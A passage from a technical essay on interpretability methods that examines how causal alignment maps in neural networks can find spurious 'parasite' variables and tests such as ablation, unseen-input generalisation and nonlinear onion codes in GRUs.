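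In a third task, Llama read a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to name the sentiment. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the noun's topic, entertainment or food, control the answer. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swapping between topics raised the probability of the required answer relative to the other answer about 37-fold.

### Plotting the output over the latent plane

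When the map works in a plane, one can examine the whole plane to see what the swap is doing. The procedure that Sutter and colleagues followed has four steps:

1. Run the test inputs and mark where each falls in the two latent coordinates.
2. Lay a grid of points over the plane.
3. At each point, take a random test input, set its two coordinates to that point while leaving all the others alone, and run the rest of the network.
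4. Colour the point by how the output changed.

For verb number, the change was the shift in log-probability from singular to plural verbs, and for addition, it was the difference between the old and new answers.

In a faithful code, inputs lie in the region that produces their own output. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern when they aligned Pythia with ordinary number agreement, with singular subjects in the singular region and plural subjects in the plural one. In the two parasitic cases, both groups of inputs lay in a region where the output didn't change. The groups differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the output changed along the other.

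Suppose one group lies at (−1, +1) and the other at (+1, −1). Swapping in the other group's first coordinate turns (−1, +1) into (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) into (−1, −1). The original inputs therefore lie on one diagonal of a square, and the swapped points lie on the other. For the carry, one swap lowers the answer by 10 and the other raises it by 10.

This suggests a simple check that needs no plot, swapping both coordinates of the plane so that the base moves to the source's corner. The output should then change as the algorithm predicts if the plane holds a variable that later layers use, but stay the same for a parasite.

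Sutter and colleagues treat the right angle between the diagonals as part of the diagnosis, but the angle is less informative than the positions of the inputs. Doubling one latent coordinate changes the angle without changing any intervention. Checking whether the two directions are parallel is more robust, because no invertible linear map can change that.

### Removing the plane

The next test is to delete the information and see whether the network still performs its task. Sutter and colleagues projected out the two-dimensional plane that their carry map used at layer 20 of Llama, setting both coordinates to zero on every sum. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. When they removed random planes at the same layer instead, accuracy was 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials.

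If the plane held the only copy of the carry, a model that lost that copy would never add the carry. It would get only about 55% of sums right, because 45 of the 100 combinations of ones digits produce a carry when the digits are drawn evenly from 0 to 9. The actual drop was much smaller, at 0.3 points, or three extra mistakes in 1,000 sums. This is about two and a half times the spread of the random trials, so the plane may matter slightly more than a random one.

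Ablation is also closely related to the plot, since projecting out the plane moves every input to (0, 0). If the inputs lie on either side of that point in a region where outputs don't change, accuracy should hardly change. The result therefore confirms what the plot shows more than it adds separate evidence.

A small drop could also mean that the model compensated for the ablation. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that language models can do this, so the result does not fully establish that the model makes no use of the plane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how later components partly make up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input. Such self-repair could hide the loss of a carry variable that the model normally uses. Comparing the later components with and without the ablation could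 reveal it. If they are compensating, some that normally contribute little should start to supply the carry.

A large drop in performance can also mislead. Hu and colleagues recount that suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song at once, but birds with permanent lesions there soon recover. The sudden silencing stops the song because it disrupts other circuits as well. Alignment maps can cause misleading drops in another way. The gender parasite's plane contains the coordinate that controls verb number, so deleting the plane would damage ordinary agreement even though the verb never depended on gender. A better test is to delete only the discriminative direction and then check the behaviour that depends on it in the algorithm. This test is not possible for the gender parasite, because the model never performs the parasitic task.

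### The interpretability illusion and the reply to it

The dispute over such matches began with a narrower case, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They describe a swap that combines two directions. The disconnected direction separates the inputs but doesn't affect later layers, and the dormant direction can change the output but hardly varies across inputs.

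Their example is a network that maps its input $x$ to three hidden neurons, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is zero for every input, and the third carries $x$ to the output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the source's value even though the third neuron hasn't changed.

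For evidence from a real model, Makelov and colleagues used indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads write a signal about which name came first, and that heads in later layers read it to predict the right name. An MLP between these two groups of heads seemed to play no significant part in the task. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each component adds its output.

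They then removed the part of each direction that had no effect on the next step. For the MLP, this was the part in the null space of its output matrix. That null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, because the matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers. For the residual stream, they used the null space of the three main heads that read the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

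| What the swap replaces | MLP activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part outside the null space | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part inside the null space | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depends on a difference that its output matrix discards. Swapping the MLP's full activations doesn't push the model towards the wrong name at all. The effect in the residual stream survives both checks, and Makelov and colleagues regard the direction there as faithful.

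Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a faithful direction may also lie partly in a null space, because earlier layers can produce variation along directions that later layers ignore. They apply the test to the third neuron of the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has the component (0, 0.4, 0.2) outside the null space. Swapping along that component alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects a neuron that both sides accept as faithful.

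That figure depends on how the swap is done. Makelov and colleagues swap the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length one. In the copying network only one direction affects the output, so a rescaled swap along it always gives 5. The third neuron then passes, but so does the illusory direction, because what remains of both spans the same line. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one 20%. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make things worse for the faithful direction, but here it makes them better. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the place of the faithful one.

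Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can halve the model's preference for the right name without changing its answer, for instance by lowering that name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that this matches the model to an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

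The criticism of the factual experiment is convincing. The criticism of the 4.2% figure is less convincing, because several components may contribute to the same signal, and three components with effects of this size would reliably change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also tested the name directions on new names and sentence templates. Their strongest evidence is that they found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so what the MLP had learned can't explain that larger effect.

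Parasite features can occur without a null space. Later layers read the gender coordinate to choose pronouns, so removing everything they can't read would leave the gender parasite untouched. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusions as a special case in which nothing reads the discriminative direction. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term they leave partly informal. We know from grammar that gender and verb number are independent, but for a carry variable, whether the directions are independent is still under investigation.

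### Comparing swapped states with natural ones

A swap can create activations that no input produces, and so fail to test the network's normal computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that common interventions often create such activations. It distinguishes harmless divergence, which stays in directions that don't affect the network's behaviour, from "pernicious" divergence, which activates hidden pathways and can cause normally dormant changes in behaviour. The paper proposes adding a loss term, the Counterfactual Latent loss, to keep swapped activations closer to the natural distribution. This makes harmful divergence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

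The earlier example of the layer with two signs shows why unnatural states can be harmless. No input produces the swapped state (0, 0), but it has the same sum as the natural state (1, −1). Later layers that compute $|h_1 + h_2|$ give the same result for both, so the swap is a fair test of those layers.

In the gender example, the opposite happens. The swapped state, (−1, +3), looks natural because it is where "the men" would lie, so comparing it with activations from all kinds of English sentences would reveal nothing wrong. Sutter and colleagues make the same point about parasites, which may fall in regions that the model's activations often occupy, though not on these inputs.

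A stricter comparison is between the swapped state and the state for a natural input that already has the values the swap is supposed to create. For "the man" with feminine gender, this input is "the woman", at (+1, −3), and the swapped state is 6 away from it in the coordinate that controls the verb. For 27 + 64 without a carry, a suitable match is 20 + 61, which has the same tens digits and the same ones digit in the sum. The analyst would collect many such matches and check whether the remaining differences affect the output. This gives the Counterfactual Latent idea a more specific target than the whole natural distribution, but it works only where such inputs exist.

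### Following the change through later layers

The same matched inputs help to check what happens after the swap. The analyst first decides which later quantities the variable should affect and which it should leave unchanged, then records them in the base run, the swapped run and the run on the matched input. If the carry swap sets a real variable, the activations that determine the tens digit should become closer to those for 20 + 61. Finally, the analyst blocks the route that the algorithm predicts and checks that the effect disappears. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend predicting where and when an effect should appear, because an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

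Makelov and colleagues give the best worked example. They calculated the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts attention between the two names in the heads that read the signal. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the one DAS had found in the residual stream, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also showed that the heads known to produce the signal write to the DAS direction. They therefore had evidence that the signal is both written to this direction and read from it, without relying on whether the swap changed the final answer.

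The same analysis exposed the problem with the MLP direction. In ordinary runs, the MLP's output along the attention-shifting direction depended only weakly on the order of the names. After the swap, the output depended strongly on the order, and in the opposite sense, so the swap had made the MLP produce a signal that it does not normally produce.

Such checks need some prior knowledge of the circuit, and they can miss a parasite if the analyst looks at too few quantities. The gender map above leaves the pronoun masculine, which reveals the parasite. But the map that Sutter and colleagues construct in their proof reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 3), taking "the man" to (+1, +3). Both the pronoun and the verb now change as the false algorithm predicts, and only the comparison with "the woman" shows that the verb coordinate is wrong.

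### Nonlinear maps

Comparisons with natural activations and with later layers carry over directly, because they depend on what the network receives and not on how the map produced it. The null-space test needs only a small change. Before applying the map, the analyst takes the part of the source's activations that doesn't affect later layers and replaces it with the corresponding part of the base's. This doesn't change what the network does with the source, so if the swap stops working, the map was relying on information that the network discards. However, a faithful map may also fail this test, as the copying network shows.

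Plotting the latent plane is harder. The analyst can still set the coordinates, invert the map and run the network, but a nonlinear map can bend the plane in any way, so angles and straight lines mean little. The result may also depend on the base, so the analyst needs a separate plot for each of many inputs. The remaining use of the plots is to check whether inputs with different values of the variable lie in regions that give different outputs.

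Ablation has no obvious neutral value. In the polar code for the left equality, deleting both neurons also destroys the direction. Setting every distance to 1.5, midway between False and True, is better, but relabelling the coordinate would change which value is midway. Replacing the coordinate with its value from a random input avoids that choice, but is effectively another interchange intervention. A parasite with high IIA would pass this test, because the swap would disrupt the output just as the algorithm predicts.

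The lookup table that could satisfy a reader constraint by writing the activations of D,E,B,C could also pass every check on the swapped run. Those activations are natural and match the intended counterfactual, and all later layers would respond to them correctly. In a network that solves the task, passing these checks would show only that the network answers D,E,B,C correctly. Evidence that the later layers use the variable would have to come from removing it in ordinary runs.

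### Codes with more than one copy

Removing a variable is an unreliable test of whether later layers use it when the network has a second copy. Suppose that two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, both hold the left equality as −1 or +1. Later layers use $p$ unless it is close to zero, in which case they use $q$. In ordinary runs the network does use $p$, and swapping $p$ changes the output correctly. But setting $p$ to zero leaves the output unchanged because later layers then use $q$, so an ablation test would wrongly reject $p$.

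Suppose the copies lie at different places in the network, and later layers add them and check the sign. An analyst who intervenes only where $p$ is stored can change $p$ from −1 to +1, but the other copy stays at −1, so the sum is zero and the output is undecided. A linear map can make the sum positive by overshooting. If the layer with $p$ has a second coordinate that is always zero and has no effect, then $w = (2, -1)$ and $u = (1, 1)$ take (−1, 0) to (3, 4), and the sum becomes $3 - 1 = 2$. This resembles a parasite, since the swap works only by pushing $p$ beyond the source's natural value of +1.

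| Test | Gender parasite | Copy with a spare | Two copies added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the base to the source's natural position | No change | Predicted change | Undecided |
| Remove the one copy that the map found | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Remove every copy | No loss | Large loss | Large loss |

Removing every copy is the only test that distinguishes the parasite from both genuine codes. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side could therefore restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

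Finding every copy in a language model is difficult. The analyst would have to search other layers and tokens for places where the variable can be read, remove them together, and compare the loss with that from removing the same number of random directions. Even if the search found no second copy, one could still exist. The landscape provides some evidence without this search. In the overshooting case, the output changes further along the same direction that separates the inputs, but in the carry plot it changed along a different diagonal. Llama may still have a spare copy of the carry elsewhere, but that would not explain why the swap at layer 20 works by pushing in that other direction.

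## Testing the map on inputs it was not trained on

A lookup table has entries only for the inputs its builder knew about, so testing an alignment map on other inputs should expose one. Unlike a limit on complexity, this test does not count against a map for being nonlinear. Its strength depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. There are four versions, from easiest to hardest:

1. New pairs. The analyst combines familiar names or objects into base and source inputs that did not occur in training.
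2. New values. The test inputs contain names or objects that no training input contained.
3. New formats or domains. The wording, language or subject matter changes, while the algorithm stays the same.
4. Predicted failures. The analyst uses the variable to forecast which inputs the network will get wrong.

### New pairs and new vectors

In their main language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues evaluated alignment maps on sentences that were not used in training, although names from the training sentences could reappear. Maps for randomly initialised Pythia models still scored perfectly, so testing only on new sentence pairs is too weak.

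Suppose a dataset uses 100 names. They form 9,900 ordered pairs, so a million training interventions would include each pair in the base input about 100 times. A map could learn, for each pair, how to make the network output either name. It would then handle most new sentences without relying on anything the network had learned.

Every test in the equality task already uses new values, because the objects are vectors of real numbers and random draws almost never repeat. RevNets still produced spurious matches in this task and in the And-Or experiments. A flexible map can easily handle new vectors from the same range, since a single rule for comparing two vectors covers them all and the only outputs are True and False. A harder test would be to train the map on objects with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5 and test it on objects outside that range, provided the network itself still got those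 right.

### Unseen names

Names are a better test than vectors because a rule that works for one name may not work for another. Sutter and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment with no names shared between training and evaluation. They used the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, intervened at layer 12, and trained rotations and RevNets on the same split. On the random model, they found no alignment even with complex maps. On the trained model, the RevNet match was perfect and the rotation match was "reasonably high".

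They do not discuss training accuracies for this split, so the failure on the random model has two possible explanations: the map may have fitted the training names and failed on the others, or it may never have fitted the training names. In the main text they call the result a failure to generalise, and in the appendix they say they could not find an alignment. The first explanation is more likely, because the same kind of map fitted random models perfectly when names overlapped. But these searches sometimes stall for thousands of steps before they succeed, and only the training accuracy would rule out a stalled search.

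The two models may differ because of how they produce names. In a random model, each name starts as a random vector unrelated to the others, and the directions that make the model output different names are also unrelated. Training the map to make the model output "Juana" or "Kristi" therefore does little to help it make the model output "Tom". A trained model presumably has attention heads that copy whichever name a positional signal picks out, as GPT-2 Small does. If the map changes that signal, the model can copy the corresponding name even if it was not in the map's training data.

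One could check this by using new names in only the source or only the base. If only the source has new names, the map has to read the pattern from an unfamiliar text but write it into a familiar one. If only the base has new names, the map has to make the network output a name that the map was not trained on. If the explanation above is right, the random model should fail mainly when the base has new names.

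This experiment comes closer than any complexity limit to what an analyst needs, because the same class of nonlinear maps passes on the trained network and fails on the random one. However, it covers one layer of one model, and random weights are an easy control. The small trained Pythia models would be a harder control, because they cannot do the task but have learned a good deal about names. A rotation also did fairly well on the trained model, so the result does not show that a variable only a nonlinear map can isolate would pass the test. Passing the test does not show that the network uses the variable either, since the parasite that joined a noun's topic to the sentiment of a sentence also worked on unseen words.

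### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard also make a philosophical argument for testing on new inputs in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It starts from an old dispute about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. An early answer was that the system's states must map to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that such mappings are far too easy to find. By this standard, a rock runs a program, because its successive physical states can be labelled as the program's first state, second state, and so on.

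David Chalmers replied with a stricter standard. Each part of a program's state must correspond to a part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the program requires, even in situations that never arise. The rock fails this standard because its labels cover only what actually happened. Causal abstraction imposes a similar requirement through interventions. The theorem about unrestricted maps strengthens the old objection by showing that almost any network can meet even this requirement.

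Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every implementation explains something. They say it would be hard to ask for more than a causal abstraction if we cared only about one fixed network and one fixed list of inputs. But in practice we see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on other inputs, or after further training, on tasks that nobody has fully specified.

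One example is a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the inner variable represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. On this view, a map that works only on the names it was trained on could still establish an implementation, but it would be a poor explanation.

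Good predictions about ordinary behaviour are not enough to identify an algorithm. And-Or and And-Or-And, for instance, give the same answers unless the network makes an internal mistake. Suppose all three pairs of objects match, but the network gets one stored variable wrong. And-Or's answer changes to False because it requires both of its variables to be true, while And-Or-And's answer stays True because it requires only one of its two. An explanation meant to predict unobserved behaviour should therefore cover the network's mistakes too.

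### Defining "native" without circularity

Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an algorithm to predict new behaviour if its variables are encoded in vehicles "native to how the system works". A vehicle is whatever in the system carries a variable's value, such as a direction in a layer. They see little hope of prediction if the vehicles are foreign to the system. This sounds right, but it would be true by definition if "native" just meant "useful for predicting new behaviour".

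Defining native codes as simple ones avoids the circularity but is wrong in some cases. The network that undoes its own twelve-layer scrambling has a native code by any reasonable standard, but there may be no simple map that isolates its variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that an interest in native vehicles only partly justifies linear maps, and they expect researchers to also need more complex geometries.

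Another option is to test which part of the system handles a new input. The analyst freezes the map, and the network's first half has to give the variable the right value when an arrow or an unfamiliar name appears. This is closer to the idea, but a RevNet map that has learned to compare any two vectors would pass by doing the comparison itself. The definition therefore has to exclude work done by the map, which again requires control networks.

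The best way to avoid circularity is to measure nativeness and generalisation separately, so that the claim that native maps generalise better could turn out false. On the original inputs, the analyst would remove the variable from ordinary runs, compare swapped states with matched natural ones, and repeat the search on control networks. Maps that do well on these tests would count as native, and the analyst would then test whether they also work better on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not propose such a procedure. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task, and say that finding it will require knowing more about how the system learns.

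### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing experiment, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested whether variables located using ordinary inputs help predict which unusual inputs a language model gets wrong. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they used five tasks: indirect object identification; PriceTag, in which the model says whether a price lies between two bounds; RAVEL, which asks for facts about entities such as cities; the multiple-choice exam MMLU; and UnlearnHP, an instruction-following task.

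For each task, Huang and colleagues changed the inputs in two ways that should not matter to someone who can do the task. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered PriceTag accuracy from 96% to 91%, and rephrasing the texts about two people lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. They chose changes that noticeably lowered accuracy because they needed the model to make mistakes in order to test predictions of them.

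Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses a rotation that DAS learned from ordinary inputs. It takes the variable's coordinates from the run on a test input $x$ and inserts them into runs on $k$ ordinary inputs $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that the model had answered correctly. In its simplest form the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_N(b_i, x) = \hat y_i\,\big],$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the algorithm's output for $b_i$ once the variable has the value it should have taken from $x$. Huang and colleagues infer that value from the test input or from the model's answer to it. If the swaps work, the model has probably handled $x$ in its usual way, and the method predicts a correct answer. Here the source is unusual and the base is ordinary, so the test checks whether the network puts a usable value in the usual place.

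They compared this score with the model's confidence in its answer and with linear probes trained to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives each method's AUC-ROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 for guessing).

| Test inputs | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on the variable | Probe on the last prompt token | Confidence |
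|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, ordinary | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| PriceTag, new currency sign | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Indirect object, ordinary | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.767 |

On ordinary PriceTag inputs, the probes did better than counterfactual simulation. With a new currency sign, the probes lost most of their accuracy, while counterfactual simulation lost little. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Huang and colleagues also found that many places in the model predict correctness on ordinary inputs, but few still do on changed inputs, and those few are the places where interventions affect the answer. This is some evidence for the claim about native vehicles, because they measured causal effect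 and generalisation separately.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation must come partly from running the rest of the model, not only from choosing the right coordinates. When the indirect-object texts had new wording, a probe on the variable's coordinates scored 0.665, while a probe on the other coordinates scored 0.749.

When the analyst infers the variable's value from the model's answer, the method also cannot detect a value that is clear but incorrect. Suppose the model misclassifies the mango text as ABAB and answers "Kristi". The inserted coordinates will then make other texts follow the ABAB pattern, which matches that answer, so the score will be high even though the answer is wrong. The method can still detect an answer that did not come from the variable, or a value too garbled to use.

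A genuine variable can also be a poor predictor of mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but some early-layer representations with high IIA predicted correctness badly. They suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. Failing to predict mistakes is therefore not a good reason to reject a map. It is more reasonable to use prediction to choose between two representations with similar IIA, as they recommend. Prediction could also be used to compare a rotation with a RevNet, but their experiments used only linear maps, so nobody yet knows whether a contrived nonlinear map would predict mistakes any worse.

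### When the match holds for only some inputs

Even a very simple map can mislead if the inputs are too similar. For example, a network might take two inputs, each 0 or 1, copy the first into a hidden neuron and output that neuron's value. An algorithm might instead copy the second input into an inner variable and output that. If the hidden neuron is mapped to the inner variable and the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network and the algorithm give the same output under every interchange intervention. They disagree on (1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the algorithm outputs 0.

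The map here is the identity, the intervention size is one, and the network uses the hidden neuron, so limits on complexity and tests of use would not detect the error. The algorithm is wrong about where the neuron's value comes from, and only an input for which the two explanations predict different values can reveal this. Requiring both inputs to be equal would make the algorithm's predictions correct, but it would still have the wrong input as the cause.

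Stating the condition is still useful, because many mechanisms in real networks work only on some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give a method for finding these conditions in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep the inputs that the network gets right and link two of them if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted output in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

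They first tried this on GPT-2 Small, which they had fine-tuned to compute $(a \wedge b) \vee c$ from three comparisons. DAS matched the final answer to an early position in the text with an IIA of about 78%. In one group of inputs, $a \wedge b$ was always false, so the answer was $c$. This suggests that the position held only $c$, and a calculation supports it. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and each true half the time, swapping only $c$ gives the wrong output when the source's $c$ is false and the two inputs differ on $a \wedge b$. That happens $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac38 = \tfrac{3}{16}$ of the time, so the expected IIA is 81%.

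In the other group, $a \wedge b$ is always true, so the answer is True whatever the value of $c$. Swaps within the group give the required output because the output does not need to change. This weakness of the method also affects an experiment on the languages spoken in different cities, where a linear map had an overall IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of around 98%, and describe the representation as highly faithful for those languages. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, as would making no swap, so a group's IIA needs the same no-swap baseline as any other IIA. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the map does not capture language in general is better supported.

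Li and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct avoids this problem. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, but questions about the first three statements and the last one mostly fell into one group, and those about the middle six into another. When they used position to predict the group of new inputs, IIA inside the first group was 90%. It rose to 98% when they predicted the group from features of the model's activations. Positions differ within this group, so most swaps have to change the answer. The position variable seems to be real but usable only near the ends of the list.

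Groups of this size are unlikely to arise by chance. If 24% of pairs were linked at random, the largest fully linked group among 1,000 inputs would contain only about ten. But a spurious map can also produce a large group by failing systematically. Given a mixture of old and new names, a map on a random Pythia model might produce one large group made up of the names it was trained on. An analyst should therefore check whether the groups reflect a difference in the network's behaviour or only the difference between training inputs and new ones. Li and colleagues tested their classifiers on unseen inputs of the same kind, which shows that the groups are stable but not that they would hold for inputs in a new format.

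### Separating the possible errors

A map may pass on new inputs because it has learned to do the task itself. It may also fail even when the variable is genuine, because the training data contained too few values, the network encodes the variable differently in different domains, or the network can't handle the new inputs at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases with further runs, but not from test accuracy alone.

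| Possible error | What to run | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the task itself | The same search and split on control networks | The map passes there too |
| Too few training values | More names, with the same number of interventions | Test accuracy rises towards training accuracy |
| The network's code is local | A fresh map on the new domain, then one map for both domains | Each domain has a good map, but no shared map works |
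| The network fails on the new inputs | The task without any intervention | Accuracy falls there as well |

The training loss constrains a map only on activations like those the training inputs produce, so even a rotation could work badly on unfamiliar names, although the network stores the pattern in the same way for every name. Adding names while keeping the number of interventions fixed matters because more interventions on the same 80 names would mostly repeat activations already covered in training.

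The shared map must come from the same class as the separate ones. A larger RevNet could distinguish the domains and apply a different rule in each, which would hide the difference the analyst is looking for. The separate maps also need their own controls, because a flexible map can succeed in each domain even if the network doesn't encode the variable in either.

Training may make false matches easier as well as true ones, as in the And-Or example, so random weights are not a sufficient control for a map that does the task itself. A better control is to keep the same trained network, map class and split, and search for an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not use. In the addition experiments, maps could make the carry add either 7 or 10. If the rule that adds 7 also works on unseen sums, success on those sums is not good evidence for the rule that adds 10.

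## Trying the tests on networks with known nonlinear codes

A constraint that rejected every match would pass most of the controls so far, so each constraint must also be tested on a network known to encode a variable nonlinearly. Such networks are hard to find because researchers usually learn what a network encodes by using the same kinds of map that are being tested.

### Storing position as size

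*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studies a suitable case, small networks that repeat a list. Each network reads up to nine symbols from a set of 30, then a start marker, and has to output the same symbols in order. The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one symbol at a time and keep a single vector of activations, called the state. At each step, a learned gate sets how much of each neuron's old activation to keep and how much new material to write in. While repeating the list, the network receives its previous output as input.

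The state at the start marker is the only link between reading a sequence and repeating it. A network with 64 neurons repeats 97% of new sequences exactly, so this state must hold the symbol at every position in some form. The task is a good test because we know this without using any alignment map.

In the small networks, the gates all close gradually together as the list goes on, so each symbol enters the state with a smaller magnitude than the one before. Each symbol is stored as a vector whose direction depends on the symbol and whose magnitude depends on its position. Csordás and colleagues compare the resulting layers to an onion.

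A toy version uses two symbols, a and b, with a neuron for each. The first symbol in a sequence adds 1 to its neuron, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.25, so the sequence a,b,a gives a = 1.25 and b = 0.5. A decoder outputs the symbol whose neuron is larger, subtracts that position's weight from the neuron, and repeats. Here neuron a is larger, so the first symbol is a, and subtracting 1 leaves a = 0.25 and b = 0.5. Now neuron b is larger, so the second symbol is b, and subtracting 0.5 leaves only a = 0.25, so the third symbol is a. This works because each weight is larger than the sum of all later weights.

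No fixed subspace holds position 2. The two neurons always add up to 1.75, so their difference, $D$, describes the whole state. Writing $\sigma_j = +1$ if symbol $j$ is a and $-1$ if it is b,

$$D = \sigma_1 + 0.5\,\sigma_2 + 0.25\,\sigma_3.$$

Changing the first symbol moves the state by 2 along this line, and changing the second moves it by 1. A swap under a linear map changes $D$ by $p\,(D_s - D_b)$, where $p$ is a fixed number. Let the base be a,a,a, with $D = 1.75$. If the source is b,a,a, with $D = -0.25$, the second symbols agree, so the output should stay a,a,a. $D$ must then stay above 1.5, which requires $p$ to be below 0.125. If the source is a,b,a, with $D = 0.75$, the output should become a,b,a. $D$ must then end up between 0.5 and 1, which requires $p$ to be between 0.75 and 1.25. No value of $p$ meets both conditions, so no linear map can produce the right output for both sources.

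A nonlinear intervention avoids this problem. To change the second symbol of a,b,a from b to a, it subtracts 0.5 from the b value and adds it to the a value. The state becomes a = 1.75 and b = 0, which decodes as a,a,a.

### The interventions on trained networks

Csordás and colleagues tried three interventions on the trained GRUs. The first used DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position, and the second looked for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The third generalised the toy intervention:

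$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(E[\text{new}] - E[\text{old}]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

Here $E$ holds a learned vector for each symbol, and $s_j$ gives each neuron its own scale at position $j$. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence, averaged over five runs.

| Neurons in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
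| Linear, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, one subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The first row reports a harder test than the others because its intervention replaced about half the symbols at once, while the other two each replaced one. But the intervention on pairs would also work if each position had its own subspace, so its failure is evidence against both linear hypotheses. With no intervention, the network would produce the intended sequence at most about 3% of the time, when the new symbol happened to equal the old one.

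A failed search is weak evidence by itself, so the researchers also trained GRUs of the same sizes that do not receive their own outputs as input. In those with 64 neurons, the linear intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time and the onion intervention 41%. DAS can therefore find a linear code in a state this small when one exists. Researchers rarely have two networks of the same size that solve the same task with different codes, and here the interventions distinguish them.

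The tests identify a nonlinear code only when both results are considered. The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the separate scales let it imitate neurons whose gates close one after another. A high onion score alone therefore shows that the formula can control a position, but not that the code is nonlinear. The decay in scale does matter in the 64-neuron network, where fixing both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1 reduced accuracy from 87% to 21%.

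The analyst also supplies the old symbol to the onion intervention, whereas an interchange intervention would have to read the symbols from the activations. Csordás and colleagues read them with a probe that peels symbols off the state one by one. They show that swapping one symbol in the resulting coordinates gives the same formula as the onion intervention whenever the probe is right, which it is for about 97% of sequences. The accuracy of the full interchange intervention is therefore inferred from two measurements.

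### Applying each constraint to the onion code

| Constraint | Verdict on the 64-neuron network | Basis |
|---|---|---|
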